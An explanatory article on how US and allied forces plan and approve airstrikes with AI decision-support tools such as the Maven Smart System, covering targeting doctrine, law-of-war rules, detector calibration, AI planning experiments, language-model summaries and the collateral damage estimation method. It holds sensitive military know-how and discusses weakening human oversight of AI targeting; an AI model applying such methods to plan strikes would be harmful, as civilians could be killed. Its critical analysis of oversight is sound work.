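# Human review of AI-generated strike plans and their civilian casualty estimates

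## How a strike is planned, reviewed and approved

Before a modern air force bombs a building, analysts and planners write a plan that states what the building is, which weapon should hit it and the casualty estimate, which is the number of civilians the strike will probably kill or injure. The approving commander, an officer with the authority to order the strike, then approves, amends or refuses the plan. In the United States armed forces and some others, AI software now does part of the planning work by picking out possible targets, matching weapons to them and drafting options for the attack, but a person still decides whether to attack.

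The officer who approves a strike usually cannot check the casualty estimate. If a plan gives a figure of three, that number comes from assumptions about how many people are in the building at that hour, combined with a model of the weapon's effects. Nobody in the room has been inside the building, and nobody can confirm the figure before the weapon lands. Yet the law requires the officer to weigh that expected harm against the military value of the strike, and armed forces cite the officer's approval as a safeguard on the whole process. Some lawyers and soldiers think the approval gives real control over what the software proposes. Others think it is close to a formality, and a third group would focus on testing the software and reviewing its legality before anyone uses it. All three groups take a fair amount about military staff work and the law of war for granted.

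### The targeting cycle

The US armed forces call their process the joint targeting cycle. The fullest public account of it is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the doctrine that all the services share, but it is out of date. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* (June 2026), the Pentagon revised the doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026 but released neither version. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the 2018 text and what Bloomberg's reporters saw. The 2018 doctrine divides the cycle into six phases, some of which can run at the same time.

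In phase 1, the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, sets objectives and issues targeting guidance. The guidance covers priorities, the criteria for identifying a target, and which decisions subordinates may make on their own.

In phase 2, target development, intelligence analysts study an enemy system, such as an air-defence network or a fuel industry, and look for the parts whose loss would matter most. Each candidate has an electronic folder for imagery, a description of what the place does, its coordinates and eventually the exact points a weapon should hit. The candidate may then go through two checks, vetting and validation. In vetting, the intelligence agencies check whether the target is what the folder describes. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target, because that would overwhelm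 the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' answer, which is meant to make the uncertainty clear, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike". In validation, a board confirms that the target serves the commander's objectives and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when forces may fire. A separate no-strike list contains hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places.

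Civilian casualties are estimated in phase 3, capabilities analysis. A weapons specialist, or "weaponeer", first works out what type and quantity of weapon would produce the desired damage, given the target's size and hardness and the angle and height of delivery. Trained and certified staff then estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property around the target. According to doctrine, these figures hold only for one weapon against one target under stated conditions, and fairly small changes in the attack can shift them. No one may decide on a strike solely by "a mechanistic or numeric process", or on casualty estimates alone. However, the level of approval a strike needs depends partly on the estimate. If the expected harm exceeds criteria set for the theatre of war, the plan goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Similarly, a casualty threshold is the number of expected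 civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher level.

In phase 4, planners match the targets to the available aircraft and munitions and bring a prioritised list to the commander, who approves, rejects or changes it. Every target with a proposed weapon must carry a casualty estimate for that weapon, but few commanders will read the target folders. Targeting staff condense each folder into a brief, planners combine the briefs into a plan, and the joint force commander normally hears a summary of the plan. A doubt that an analyst recorded in phase 2 reaches the commander only if it is kept in the brief, the plan and the summary.

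In phase 5, execution, units plan their missions in detail and confirm that the target's location and identity still match the folder. They need positive identification, which means identifying the target by observing and analysing its own characteristics. Phase 6, combat assessment, examines whether the strike had its intended effect and whether to attack again.

NATO's six-phase cycle is close to the American one, and NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2016) gives phase 5 the same name. Germany entered a reservation to record that attacking something on the no-strike list is not always illegal, because it may be there only as a matter of policy. Italy entered one about when in the cycle forces must obtain positive identification.

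### The lawyer, and the clock

The legal adviser, called the staff judge advocate in US usage, reviews the choice of targets and the assignment of forces but contributes no product of their own to the folder. The adviser tells the commander whether the plan complies with the law, and the commander makes the decision. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require that a legal adviser be immediately available and recommend consulting one at every level of command. Because the adviser works largely from the same folder as everyone else, they can stop a plan that is unlawful on its stated facts, such as one that names a working hospital as the target, but are much less likely to notice when the folder wrongly lists a hospital as a barracks.

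Homeland Security News Wire's *The Dangers of Hegseth’s “Warfighter” Ethos* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, recounts that he removed the most senior military lawyers soon after taking office and in March 2026 ordered an overhaul of the military's legal offices. A lawyer may still be present for every strike, but may not object freely.

The amount of this staff work done before a strike depends mostly on the time available. Deliberate targeting deals with targets the staff already knows about. These targets go through development, validation and listing, and the force either attacks them at a set time or holds them "on call" until they appear. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during the current period of operations, usually 24 hours, such as a missile launcher on the move or a commander who has just used a phone. The staff follows a compressed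 sequence called find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Validation, the choice of weapon, the casualty estimate and the approval all happen in the "target" step, within minutes or hours.

Doctrine sets the same standard of rigour for deliberate and dynamic targets, but states that dynamic targets "might not be characterized to the same level of detail". When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the approval process to be much shorter. Distribution of the services' detailed manual for dynamic strikes, ALSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), is restricted, so the public cannot tell what a commander must see before approving such a strike.

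Dynamic strikes are no longer a minor part of bombing campaigns. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, CNN, May 2026) reports that the retired general Michael Kurilla described a system his former command had built to strike over a thousand targets dynamically every 24 hours. Kurilla, who ran the US bombing campaign against Iran in 2025, said his successor was using the same system in the 2026 war.

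### The rules the plan has to satisfy

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of its rules matter for every strike.

The principle of distinction in Article 48 requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against the military ones. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A school can become a military objective when enemy troops occupy it and stop being one when they leave, which is one reason the age of the intelligence matters so much.

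Article 57, on precautions in attack, binds both those who plan an attack and those who decide on it. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective advance warning where circumstances permit. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, or that the civilian harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, an analysis published at West Point, observes that the meaning of "feasible" has changed with new ways of gathering and combining information. On that reading, a force with software that can cross-check a target against recent imagery may have to use it.

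The proportionality rule, in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57, forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what was expected before the attack, not on the outcome. Passing it does not remove the duty to take precautions. If a smaller bomb at night would do the same job and spare the three people in the example above, the commander should choose that option, even if three deaths would not have been excessive. The proportionality test then applies to the harm that feasible precautions could not remove.

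The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel is not a party either. Both are still bound by customary international law, the rules that states follow out of a sense of legal obligation. *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I*, a review of US documents in a 2011 yearbook, found no single authoritative list of the articles that the United States regards as custom. The United States does accept distinction, proportionality and a duty to take feasible precautions as binding. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include all three in the targeting doctrine, and its definition of military objective follows the treaty's wording.

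The disagreements are over narrow points. US doctrine counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort as military objectives, which is a wider reading than the treaty's text suggests. The Pentagon has also denied that customary law requires an attacker choosing between targets of similar military value to pick the one that endangers the fewest civilians. Article 57(3) of the treaty contains that rule, and some scholars insist that it binds all states.

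On other points, the American position has moved closer to that of its critics. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual once suggested that commanders need not count civilians in or near a military objective when judging proportionality. The Pentagon removed those passages in December 2016, and a critic of the earlier text, writing for Just Security, thought this was perhaps the most significant change of all. In July 2023 it revised the manual again, instructing personnel to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise. It also added a subsection on feasible precautions to verify targets, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*.

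None of these texts specifies how many deaths are "excessive". Lawyers therefore apply the standard of the reasonable military commander, which is whether a competent officer, acting in good faith on the information reasonably available at the time, would have expected the harm to be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its commentary on the Protocol, allows commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement, but the margin has limits. In the Galić case of 2003, the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the available information. A strike that kills forty people may therefore be lawful if the commander had good grounds to expect three deaths. If forty deaths were likely and the target was trivial, the strike may be unlawful even if nobody dies.

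Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that investigators looking into a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, and by extension on the output of any AI system used to produce it. An officer who does not know how often the software is wrong will find that question hard to answer.

### Recommending, selecting, and the "loop"

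An AI decision-support system analyses data and recommends targets, weapons or plans, but leaves the decision to attack to a person. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The distinction still has practical consequences. The Pentagon's main policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, concerns weapon systems. It requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as Lyngaas points out, does not specify what level is appropriate. A separate question is whether software that only makes recommendations needs a weapons review, which is a state's legal examination of a new weapon or method of warfare before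 use.

With a "human in the loop", nothing happens until a person acts, while with a "human on the loop", the system proceeds by itself as a person watches and can intervene. If the person is tired, distracted or overloaded and does nothing, the strike goes ahead only in the on-the-loop system.

Official thinking on automation in targeting has shifted since 2018. A Joint Chiefs of Staff document from that year described it as decision-support technology and advised commanders to automate steps where possible, but warned them to "avoid the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise". The April 2026 revision, as Bloomberg quotes it, calls human-in-the-loop systems current practice and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, and it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas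 in relying on AI alone. A Pentagon official replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This reply is compatible with the revision, which discusses autonomy as a future possibility.

### What approval is supposed to do

People who argue about human approval often have different purposes for it in mind. One purpose is to catch errors, such as the wrong building, an old photograph, or an estimate of three civilian casualties that leaves out the families sheltering in the basement. To catch these, the officer needs information from outside the plan, or at least the time and skill to notice inconsistencies within it, and having the authority to order the strike doesn't provide either.

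The approving officer may also weigh harm against advantage. The officer takes the figure of three as given and asks whether three probable deaths are excessive for this fuel depot on this day. A commander is well placed to judge this, because the depot's value depends on the campaign, which the commander knows better than any analyst. But any error in the estimate carries over into that judgment. If the estimate should have been thirty, even a conscientious officer has not considered whether thirty deaths would be excessive.

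A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the human operator and the chain of command, not the software. Requiring an officer's approval helps place that responsibility on a person, even when the officer knows very little, because it records who authorized the strike and gives investigators someone to question. It may also make the officer more careful. But under the reasonable commander standard, an officer who relied in good faith on a wrong estimate, and had no reason to doubt it, may have broken no rule. If the analysts and the software's makers also took reasonable care, the armed force can identify who approved the strike and still find nobody at fault for the deaths.

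## What AI systems put before a commander

Whether an officer reasonably relied on a plan depends partly on what the software displayed and how much of it anyone could have checked. A machine-generated strike plan usually combines the output of several programs. One finds objects in images and gives each a confidence score. Others rank the possible targets, pair them with weapons, draft alternative ways of carrying out the same task, and predict how each would turn out. A language model may then turn all of this into a page of prose.

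*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues against criticising military "AI" in general, because an objection to one kind of system often does not hold for another. Reviewing a strike plan also depends on the kind of system involved. An officer can look at the photograph behind a detection, but has nothing comparable to examine when a language model ranks one target above another.

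### Project Maven

The main American example is the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in April 2017 as a narrow experiment. Drones were sending back more video than analysts could watch, and Newsmax describes operators searching frame by frame for objects that might appear only for a moment.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven day to day, wanted more than a video-screening tool. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, discusses him in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026). Cukor was an intelligence officer, and having to work from paper records had infuriated him. Much of his fight was to get around the intelligence branch and deliver AI directly to the people running operations. That saves time, but it may also let a detection bypass the analysts who would otherwise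 have questioned it.

Google was the first big contractor but let its contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees signed a protest letter. Palantir, a data-analytics company, built the interface that the armed forces now use. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others make the models that recognise objects, as Manson explained in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). She said there were more than 25,000 accounts, spread across every US regional command.

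Maven combines satellite imagery, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals with information on where forces are deployed. Manson compares the display to Google Earth, with white dots that give a location's coordinates and elevation, what is there, and whether it is friendly or hostile. In a demonstration that Newsmax describes, a Pentagon official showed how Maven turns an observed threat into a targeting task, weighs the available aircraft and weapons, and presents a commander with options. By September 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, was describing an expansion into modelling and simulation. Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026).

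Officials have confirmed only parts of this for actual strikes. In February 2024, the chief technology officer of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for a night of strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, calls this the first such public statement about individual strikes. Central Command has acknowledged using a variety of AI tools in the 2026 war with Iran and said they can cut work that took hours or days to seconds. When Manson spoke to Hendrix in April, Central Command had not named Maven as one of them, and Manson was relying on her own reporting that it was. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, senior US officials have gone further, saying Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

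The most dramatic claims about speed come from Palantir, which sells the product. In March 2026 its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about a thousand targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now planned twice as many in two weeks. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* reports that by October he was telling CBS that a thousand strikes in a day used to need 50 people for two weeks and now needed one person for four hours. The two comparisons don't fit together well, though he may have been describing different kinds of work. If the October figure is right, the planner has about 14 seconds per strike on average.

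### From an image to a target

Developers build a detector by showing a neural network many images in which people have marked and named the objects. Training adjusts the network until its output matches those markings. Given a new image, the network draws a box around anything that resembles a class of object it has learned, and attaches a label and a score.

The labels can be cruder than a commander would like. An object in drone video may occupy as little as three pixels, and in one case Microsoft gave up on finer categories and sorted everything into "people" and "vehicles". Experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries. A detector that outputs only "person" does not help an officer apply the principle of distinction. Manson stresses that this was an early case and that the models improved, especially after 2022, when the United States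 began passing "points of interest" to Ukraine. On one occasion, Ukrainian forces received a tip about what the Americans had identified as a mobile missile launcher and hit it 18 minutes later.

A detection is the easiest part of the plan to trace. An analyst can open the image, which has a time and a place, and disagree with the label. But the image shows only what the sensor captured, so it may confirm that a building is there but not who uses it.

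Many targets come from an existing list rather than a new detection. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former military leaders who said that AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets, while fixed sites come from a list that Central Command has compiled over decades. A plan that software drafted this morning can therefore contain coordinates that a person entered years ago. For a target from that list, the officer should ask when somebody last looked at the site, which has little to do with a detector's accuracy.

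### What a confidence score measures

A detection might appear on screen marked "launcher, 91%". This means a 91% chance that the object is a launcher only if someone has checked scores like it against results, though most people would read it that way.

In a common design, the network first computes a raw value for each class, say 4 for "launcher", 1.5 for "lorry" and 0 for "building". It then raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each value and divides each result by the total, so that the scores add up to 1. Here the launcher gets 54.6 out of 60.1, or 91%. This calculation doesn't take into account how often the network has been right. The score reflects how strongly the image matched the patterns from training, compared with the other classes. If the object is a water tanker and the network has no class for water tankers, the scores for the classes it does have must still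 add up to 1, so a wrong class can get a high score.

Calibration is the match between such scores and what turns out to be true over many cases. A detector is calibrated if, for every score *s*, the proportion of correct answers among detections with that score is also *s*:

P(correct | score = *s*) = *s*

To check whether a detection's score matches its chance of being right, testers need a large set of detections already known to be right or wrong. They group these by score and count the correct ones in each group. If 600 of 1,000 detections scored at about 0.9 are correct, then a score of 0.9 on those images means a 60% chance of being right, and the developers can correct the display accordingly.

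The correction holds only while new images resemble the test images, including in their mix of objects, which matters as much as the weather or the camera angle. Suppose a detector correctly flags 90% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1% of lorries as launchers. In a depot with 100 launchers and 100 lorries, it flags 91 objects, of which 90 are launchers. On a motorway with 10 launchers among 10,000 lorries, it flags 109, of which only 9 are launchers. The detector's error rates are the same in both places, but an officer who trusted it in the depot would be badly misled on the motorway.

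A targeting system's stated confidence can far exceed its accuracy. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, told Defense One that an experimental Air Force system had reported 90% confidence while being about 25% accurate in real conditions. Simpson called the system "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data, according to Military Times. The case is old and the system was experimental, so it is weak evidence of how accurate detectors are today. But any detector can be overconfident in conditions its developers didn't train it for.

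Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times. These figures don't separate launchers that the software missed from lorries that it mistook for launchers, and mostly the second kind of error gets civilians killed. They also don't show how confident the software was when it was wrong.

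The 60% may be well out of date, because the models have had more than two years to improve since then. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven has performed in Iran. A more recent indication comes from the war in Ukraine, though it concerns different software. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. He expected it to do better against targets in the open, and many of Iran's fixed bases may be in the open.

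A commander approving a strike can't recompute a confidence score but can ask how often detections with that score, from that sensor and over that kind of terrain, have been correct. If the staff has no such record, the commander would do better to ignore the score and have someone look at the image.

### Ranking targets and choosing weapons

A ranked list shows the commander which targets to consider first. How well anyone can check the order depends on how it was produced. Decision-support software has existed since the 1970s, and the early versions used hand-written rules. If a rule gives half the weight to a target's military value and half to how soon it is likely to move, a staff officer can redo the sum and dispute the weights. Wood and colleagues describe a shift since then towards systems that learn patterns from data. Those patterns don't reduce to a few weights that an officer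 could read. A language model's ranking is harder still to check, because rewording the request can change the order.

Commanders can judge the top of a ranked target list fairly well, since they set the campaign's objectives and know what they want to destroy. They are much less able to notice what is missing. If a target is ranked 400th on a day when the force can attack 300, nobody may ever discuss it.

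Pairing weapons with targets is an easier problem. The software searches for a good match using the target's type and location, the aircraft and munitions within reach, and stored data on each weapon's effects. A weaponeer with the same data can check the result by rerunning the calculation. The choice of weapon is also an input to the casualty estimate.

Predicted outcomes rest on the same kind of stored figures. If a missile has an 80% chance of destroying a launcher, two missiles have a 96% chance, because the launcher survives only if both fail, and 0.2 × 0.2 is 0.04. An officer can check that arithmetic quickly, but it assumes that the two shots succeed or fail independently, which may not be true. If the coordinates are wrong, both missiles will hit the same wrong place, and the 96% figure will not apply.

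### Testing machine-made plans against human staff

The US Air Force tested planning software in 2025 in three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The first took place in Las Vegas in April, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. The Air Force claimed that the software tested there sped up planning sevenfold without adding mistakes.

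In the second experiment, in July, six companies and one military team had two weeks to write software that would find the best available weapon for an identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as human staff, and had accuracy "on par with human performance". One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and the Air Force believed a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90%.

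A general on the programme was more guarded in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He said the machine produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while humans produced three in about 16 minutes, but the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Their mistakes were subtle, such as failing to account for which sensor suited the weather. His remarks are consistent with the official account, because human plans contain mistakes too. But such a mistake is hard to spot, and a reviewer who knows little about sensors is unlikely to catch it.

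The number of options makes the reviewer's job harder. Two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be faulty, and if 90% were valid, about 30 would be. No commander will read 300 options, so people or software must first cut them down to a handful, and the quality of the plan the commander sees depends heavily on how they make that selection.

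The third experiment, in September, produced the figures advocates of the technology are most likely to quote. The software and staff from the United States, Canada and Britain had to devise whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own report, Henley gives the best tool a score of 97% for plans that were "viable and tactically valid". Human staff scored 48% and took about 19 minutes, while the tools took less than a minute.

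That is a large difference, but the conditions favoured the software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, described several of them in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the staff outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar, unclassified material, and people forgot parts of it but the best software did not. The company with the 97% score had also reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its tool could process them. Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in making a plan that a force can execute.

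Some of this still counts in the software's favour, because real wars also give tired people unfamiliar problems and too much to read, and a tool that handles both could be useful. But the 97% figure is for the best tool in the group, and a force that buys software can't assume it will get the best one. Henley also reports that organisers added weather by hand, through scripted events such as an airfield closure. The result therefore offers little reassurance about the sensor-and-weather mistakes from July.

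The score also covers less than a commander needs to know. Ohlund said the tools had taken into account risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and routes, but he did not mention civilians. A plan could be viable by these measures, with enough fuel and the right bomb, and still send the aircraft to a school.

Experienced planners can check a course of action piece by piece because they know how to calculate fuel, timings and routes. But if planners take 16 minutes to write three plans, properly checking ten AI-generated ones will use up most of the time saved. An officer who wants to keep the speed can only pick or reject a plan without a proper check. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third experiment, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start, which suits a planner who has time to find what is missing.

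### Text written by a language model

Accounts differ on what language models have done inside Maven. For most of the Iran war, the model was Anthropic's Claude. Newsmax says it let people ask Maven questions in ordinary English. According to Futurism, sources told the New York Times that Claude worked with Maven to "identify points of interest" for intelligence officers. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, people familiar with the system told the BBC that data from Maven went to Claude and other language models, which helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors.

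Military Times makes the strongest claims, saying that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance, partly on its own, and automatically drafts a legal justification for each strike. It cites no source for this, and the officials' public statements are less detailed. The claim about legal drafting could well be true, but it has less support than the claim about one-page reports.

The one-page reports matter on their own because a summary may be the only text an approving officer sees. If each sentence links to its source record, the officer or an aide can compare the two. But links don't help with what the summary leaves out. For example, an analyst may have written that a building was "possibly" a headquarters, based on a photograph from several years ago. If the summary drops both the "possibly" and the date, nothing on the page will look wrong.

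Warnings can also be missed for reasons unrelated to language models. Investigators looking into the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, found that an analyst's note about changes at the site had been missed, partly because the military's systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. CNN's sources instead said that the target-development platform displayed alerts about outdated intelligence and that officials ignored them to move faster, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

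When an officer asks a language model why one target ranks above another, the model writes a plausible explanation after the fact, which may not describe how the software produced the ranking. Asking again may produce different reasons for the same ranking. The officer can judge the argument and check any facts in it, but can't use it to reconstruct the calculation.

A draft legal justification has a similar weakness. If the target folder contains a mistake, the draft will repeat it, and a well-written argument might make a legal adviser less inclined to check the facts behind it. The adviser can still compare the draft with the law and the folder, and may find it useful.

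The Pentagon has since replaced Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, though officials and other sources disagree about when. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Several people familiar with the matter said Claude was embedded in Maven and had still been in use a week earlier, including in operations against Iran, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Later that month, Sankar told CBS that the department now relied on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose parameters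 are public and which customers can run on their own machines.

He didn't specify which of them writes the summaries or ranks the targets, and this may vary between commands. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the slow removal of Claude showed these models are not "just plug and play". A staff that has spent months learning where one model's summaries go wrong also has to start again with the next. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both, but popularity and speed don't measure how often the summaries are right.

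## How civilian casualty estimates are made and which parts can be checked

A commander needs a forecast of civilian harm to judge proportionality, and US forces have a standard procedure for producing one. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sets it out in Instruction 3160.01. The latest publicly available edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). A training syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, which the Pentagon has apparently not released, so some of the rules have probably changed since 2015. The basic method goes back at least to the Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides.

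The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the US method's output a conservative description of risk and warn against mistaking the values for "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". The French armed forces' doctrine centre similarly presents the French method as a decision aid rather than a restriction (CICDE, 2014). Americans who apply the US method qualify in a five-day course, with about 19 hours of lectures and 12 of exercises. Under the 2015 rules, they must then produce accurate estimates under supervision at their own command before they may work on real strikes.

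### Five levels of analysis

The analyst starts by drawing a circle around the target, or around the exact point the weapon should hit, and looking for anything civilian inside it. If there is nothing, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. If there is something, the analyst moves up to the next of five levels, which uses more detailed data and usually puts more restrictions on the weapon, so the circle shrinks.

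The size of the circle comes from tables of effect radii, which weapons specialists compile from tests, combat observations and computer models. At the first three levels, the radius is the distance beyond which a person has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. The tables assume the person is standing in the open, on rolling ground, in a summer-weight uniform. At level 4, the radius is the distance beyond which a building has less than a 1% chance of damage from the blast.

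Each radius also includes an allowance for missing. A bomb may land away from its aimpoint, and the coordinates may be slightly off to begin with. The method expresses each error as the distance that covers 90% of cases, and combines the two like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

If 90% of bombs land within 6 metres of the aimpoint and 90% of coordinates are within 8 metres of the true position, the total error is 10 metres. This 10-metre allowance covers ordinary inaccuracy, but not a bomb whose guidance fails or precise coordinates for the wrong building.

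Level 1 uses a single radius around the target, large enough for nearly every conventional weapon in the US inventory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call Level 1 the most important and complex step, because everything later depends on what the analyst finds. The analyst confirms that somebody has positively identified the target, outlines it on an image, checks whether civilians also use it, and marks every protected or civilian structure within the radius. Small buildings count unless they are clearly uninhabitable. Chemical plants, refineries and dams need separate analysis, because damage to them can harm people far outside the radius. If the analyst has no image less than 90 days old, the commander must hear about the extra risk.

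At level 2, the analyst assumes a guided weapon and uses the largest radius in that class. At level 3, the analyst also accounts for the particular warhead and fuze. A bomb with a delayed fuze can explode underground or deep inside the target building, where the soil or building absorbs many of the fragments but produces debris of its own.

Level 4 also accounts for how neighbouring buildings are constructed, since a blast that brings down a weak house may leave a concrete one standing. At this level, the analyst assumes that civilians are indoors, because nobody can predict where passers-by will be. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although operations have shown that this debris is a significant hazard to civilians.

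No one calculates a number of casualties until level 5. A target reaches that level when something civilian remains inside the circle after the earlier adjustments. It also reaches level 5 if civilians use the target itself, if there may be human shields, or if an attack could release something toxic that a different weapon or fuze wouldn't contain.

A plan marked "4 low" therefore contains no casualty figure. The label means that the analyst found no known civilian object inside the circle, under the assumptions for that weapon and fuze, but a hurried officer could easily read it as a forecast of zero casualties. The casualty estimate that doctrine requires for every target may consist of only a level, the word "low" and a list of restrictions.

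### The calculation at level 5

For each affected building or outdoor site, the analyst multiplies three numbers:

casualties = (affected floor area ÷ 1,000) × population density × casualty factor

The affected floor area is the building's length times its width times its number of floors, times the share of the building inside the circle. The analyst estimates that share by eye, to the nearest 5%. The density is the number of people per 1,000 square feet (about 93 square metres). It comes from a table with separate values for day, night and special events for more than two dozen kinds of place, including village houses, hospitals, foundries and stadiums. Each regional command is responsible for the tables for its own area and requests them from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre. The public text includes only an empty form, so outsiders can't see what density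 the US military assumes for, say, a block of flats in Tehran at night.

The casualty factor is the share of those people likely to be killed or injured. The analyst divides the circle into an inner disc with half the radius and an outer ring. The factor is 1.0 for affected outdoor sites and for buildings that reach into the inner disc, which means everyone there counts as a casualty. It is 0.25 for buildings that only the outer ring touches.

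A simplified estimate starts with a circle 50 metres in radius, which covers about 7,850 square metres. If 10 people live on every 1,000 square metres, about 79 people are inside. Multiplying by a casualty factor of 0.25 gives an estimate of about 20 casualties.

The real procedure would give a different figure from that one, because it counts floor space in individual buildings rather than the whole circle and applies 0.25 only to buildings in the outer ring. Suppose the 79 people are spread evenly and all indoors. The inner disc is a quarter of the area, so it contains about 20 of them, who all count. The other 59 are in the outer ring, where a quarter of them count, or about 15, which brings the total to about 35. If the same bomb were used and all 79 people were outdoors, at a market for example, the estimate would be 79.

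The casualty estimate is proportional to the population density. In the simplified case, 2 people per 1,000 square metres would give about 4 casualties, and 40 would give about 79. Time of day matters because it changes how many people are in a building. In the example below, a school and a block of flats both lie in the outer ring, with 1,000 and 2,000 square metres of affected floor space respectively. The densities are invented.

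| | Day | Night | Evening event at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the affected part of the school | 100 | 0 | 150 |
| People in the affected part of the flats | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Total people | 120 | 60 | 210 |
| Casualty estimate (factor 0.25, rounded up) | 30 | 15 | 53 |

If the casualty threshold is 20, the plan qualifies as low, but the force may attack only at night and not during the event at the school. This restriction is a benefit of the method because waiting until the school is empty would probably spare people.

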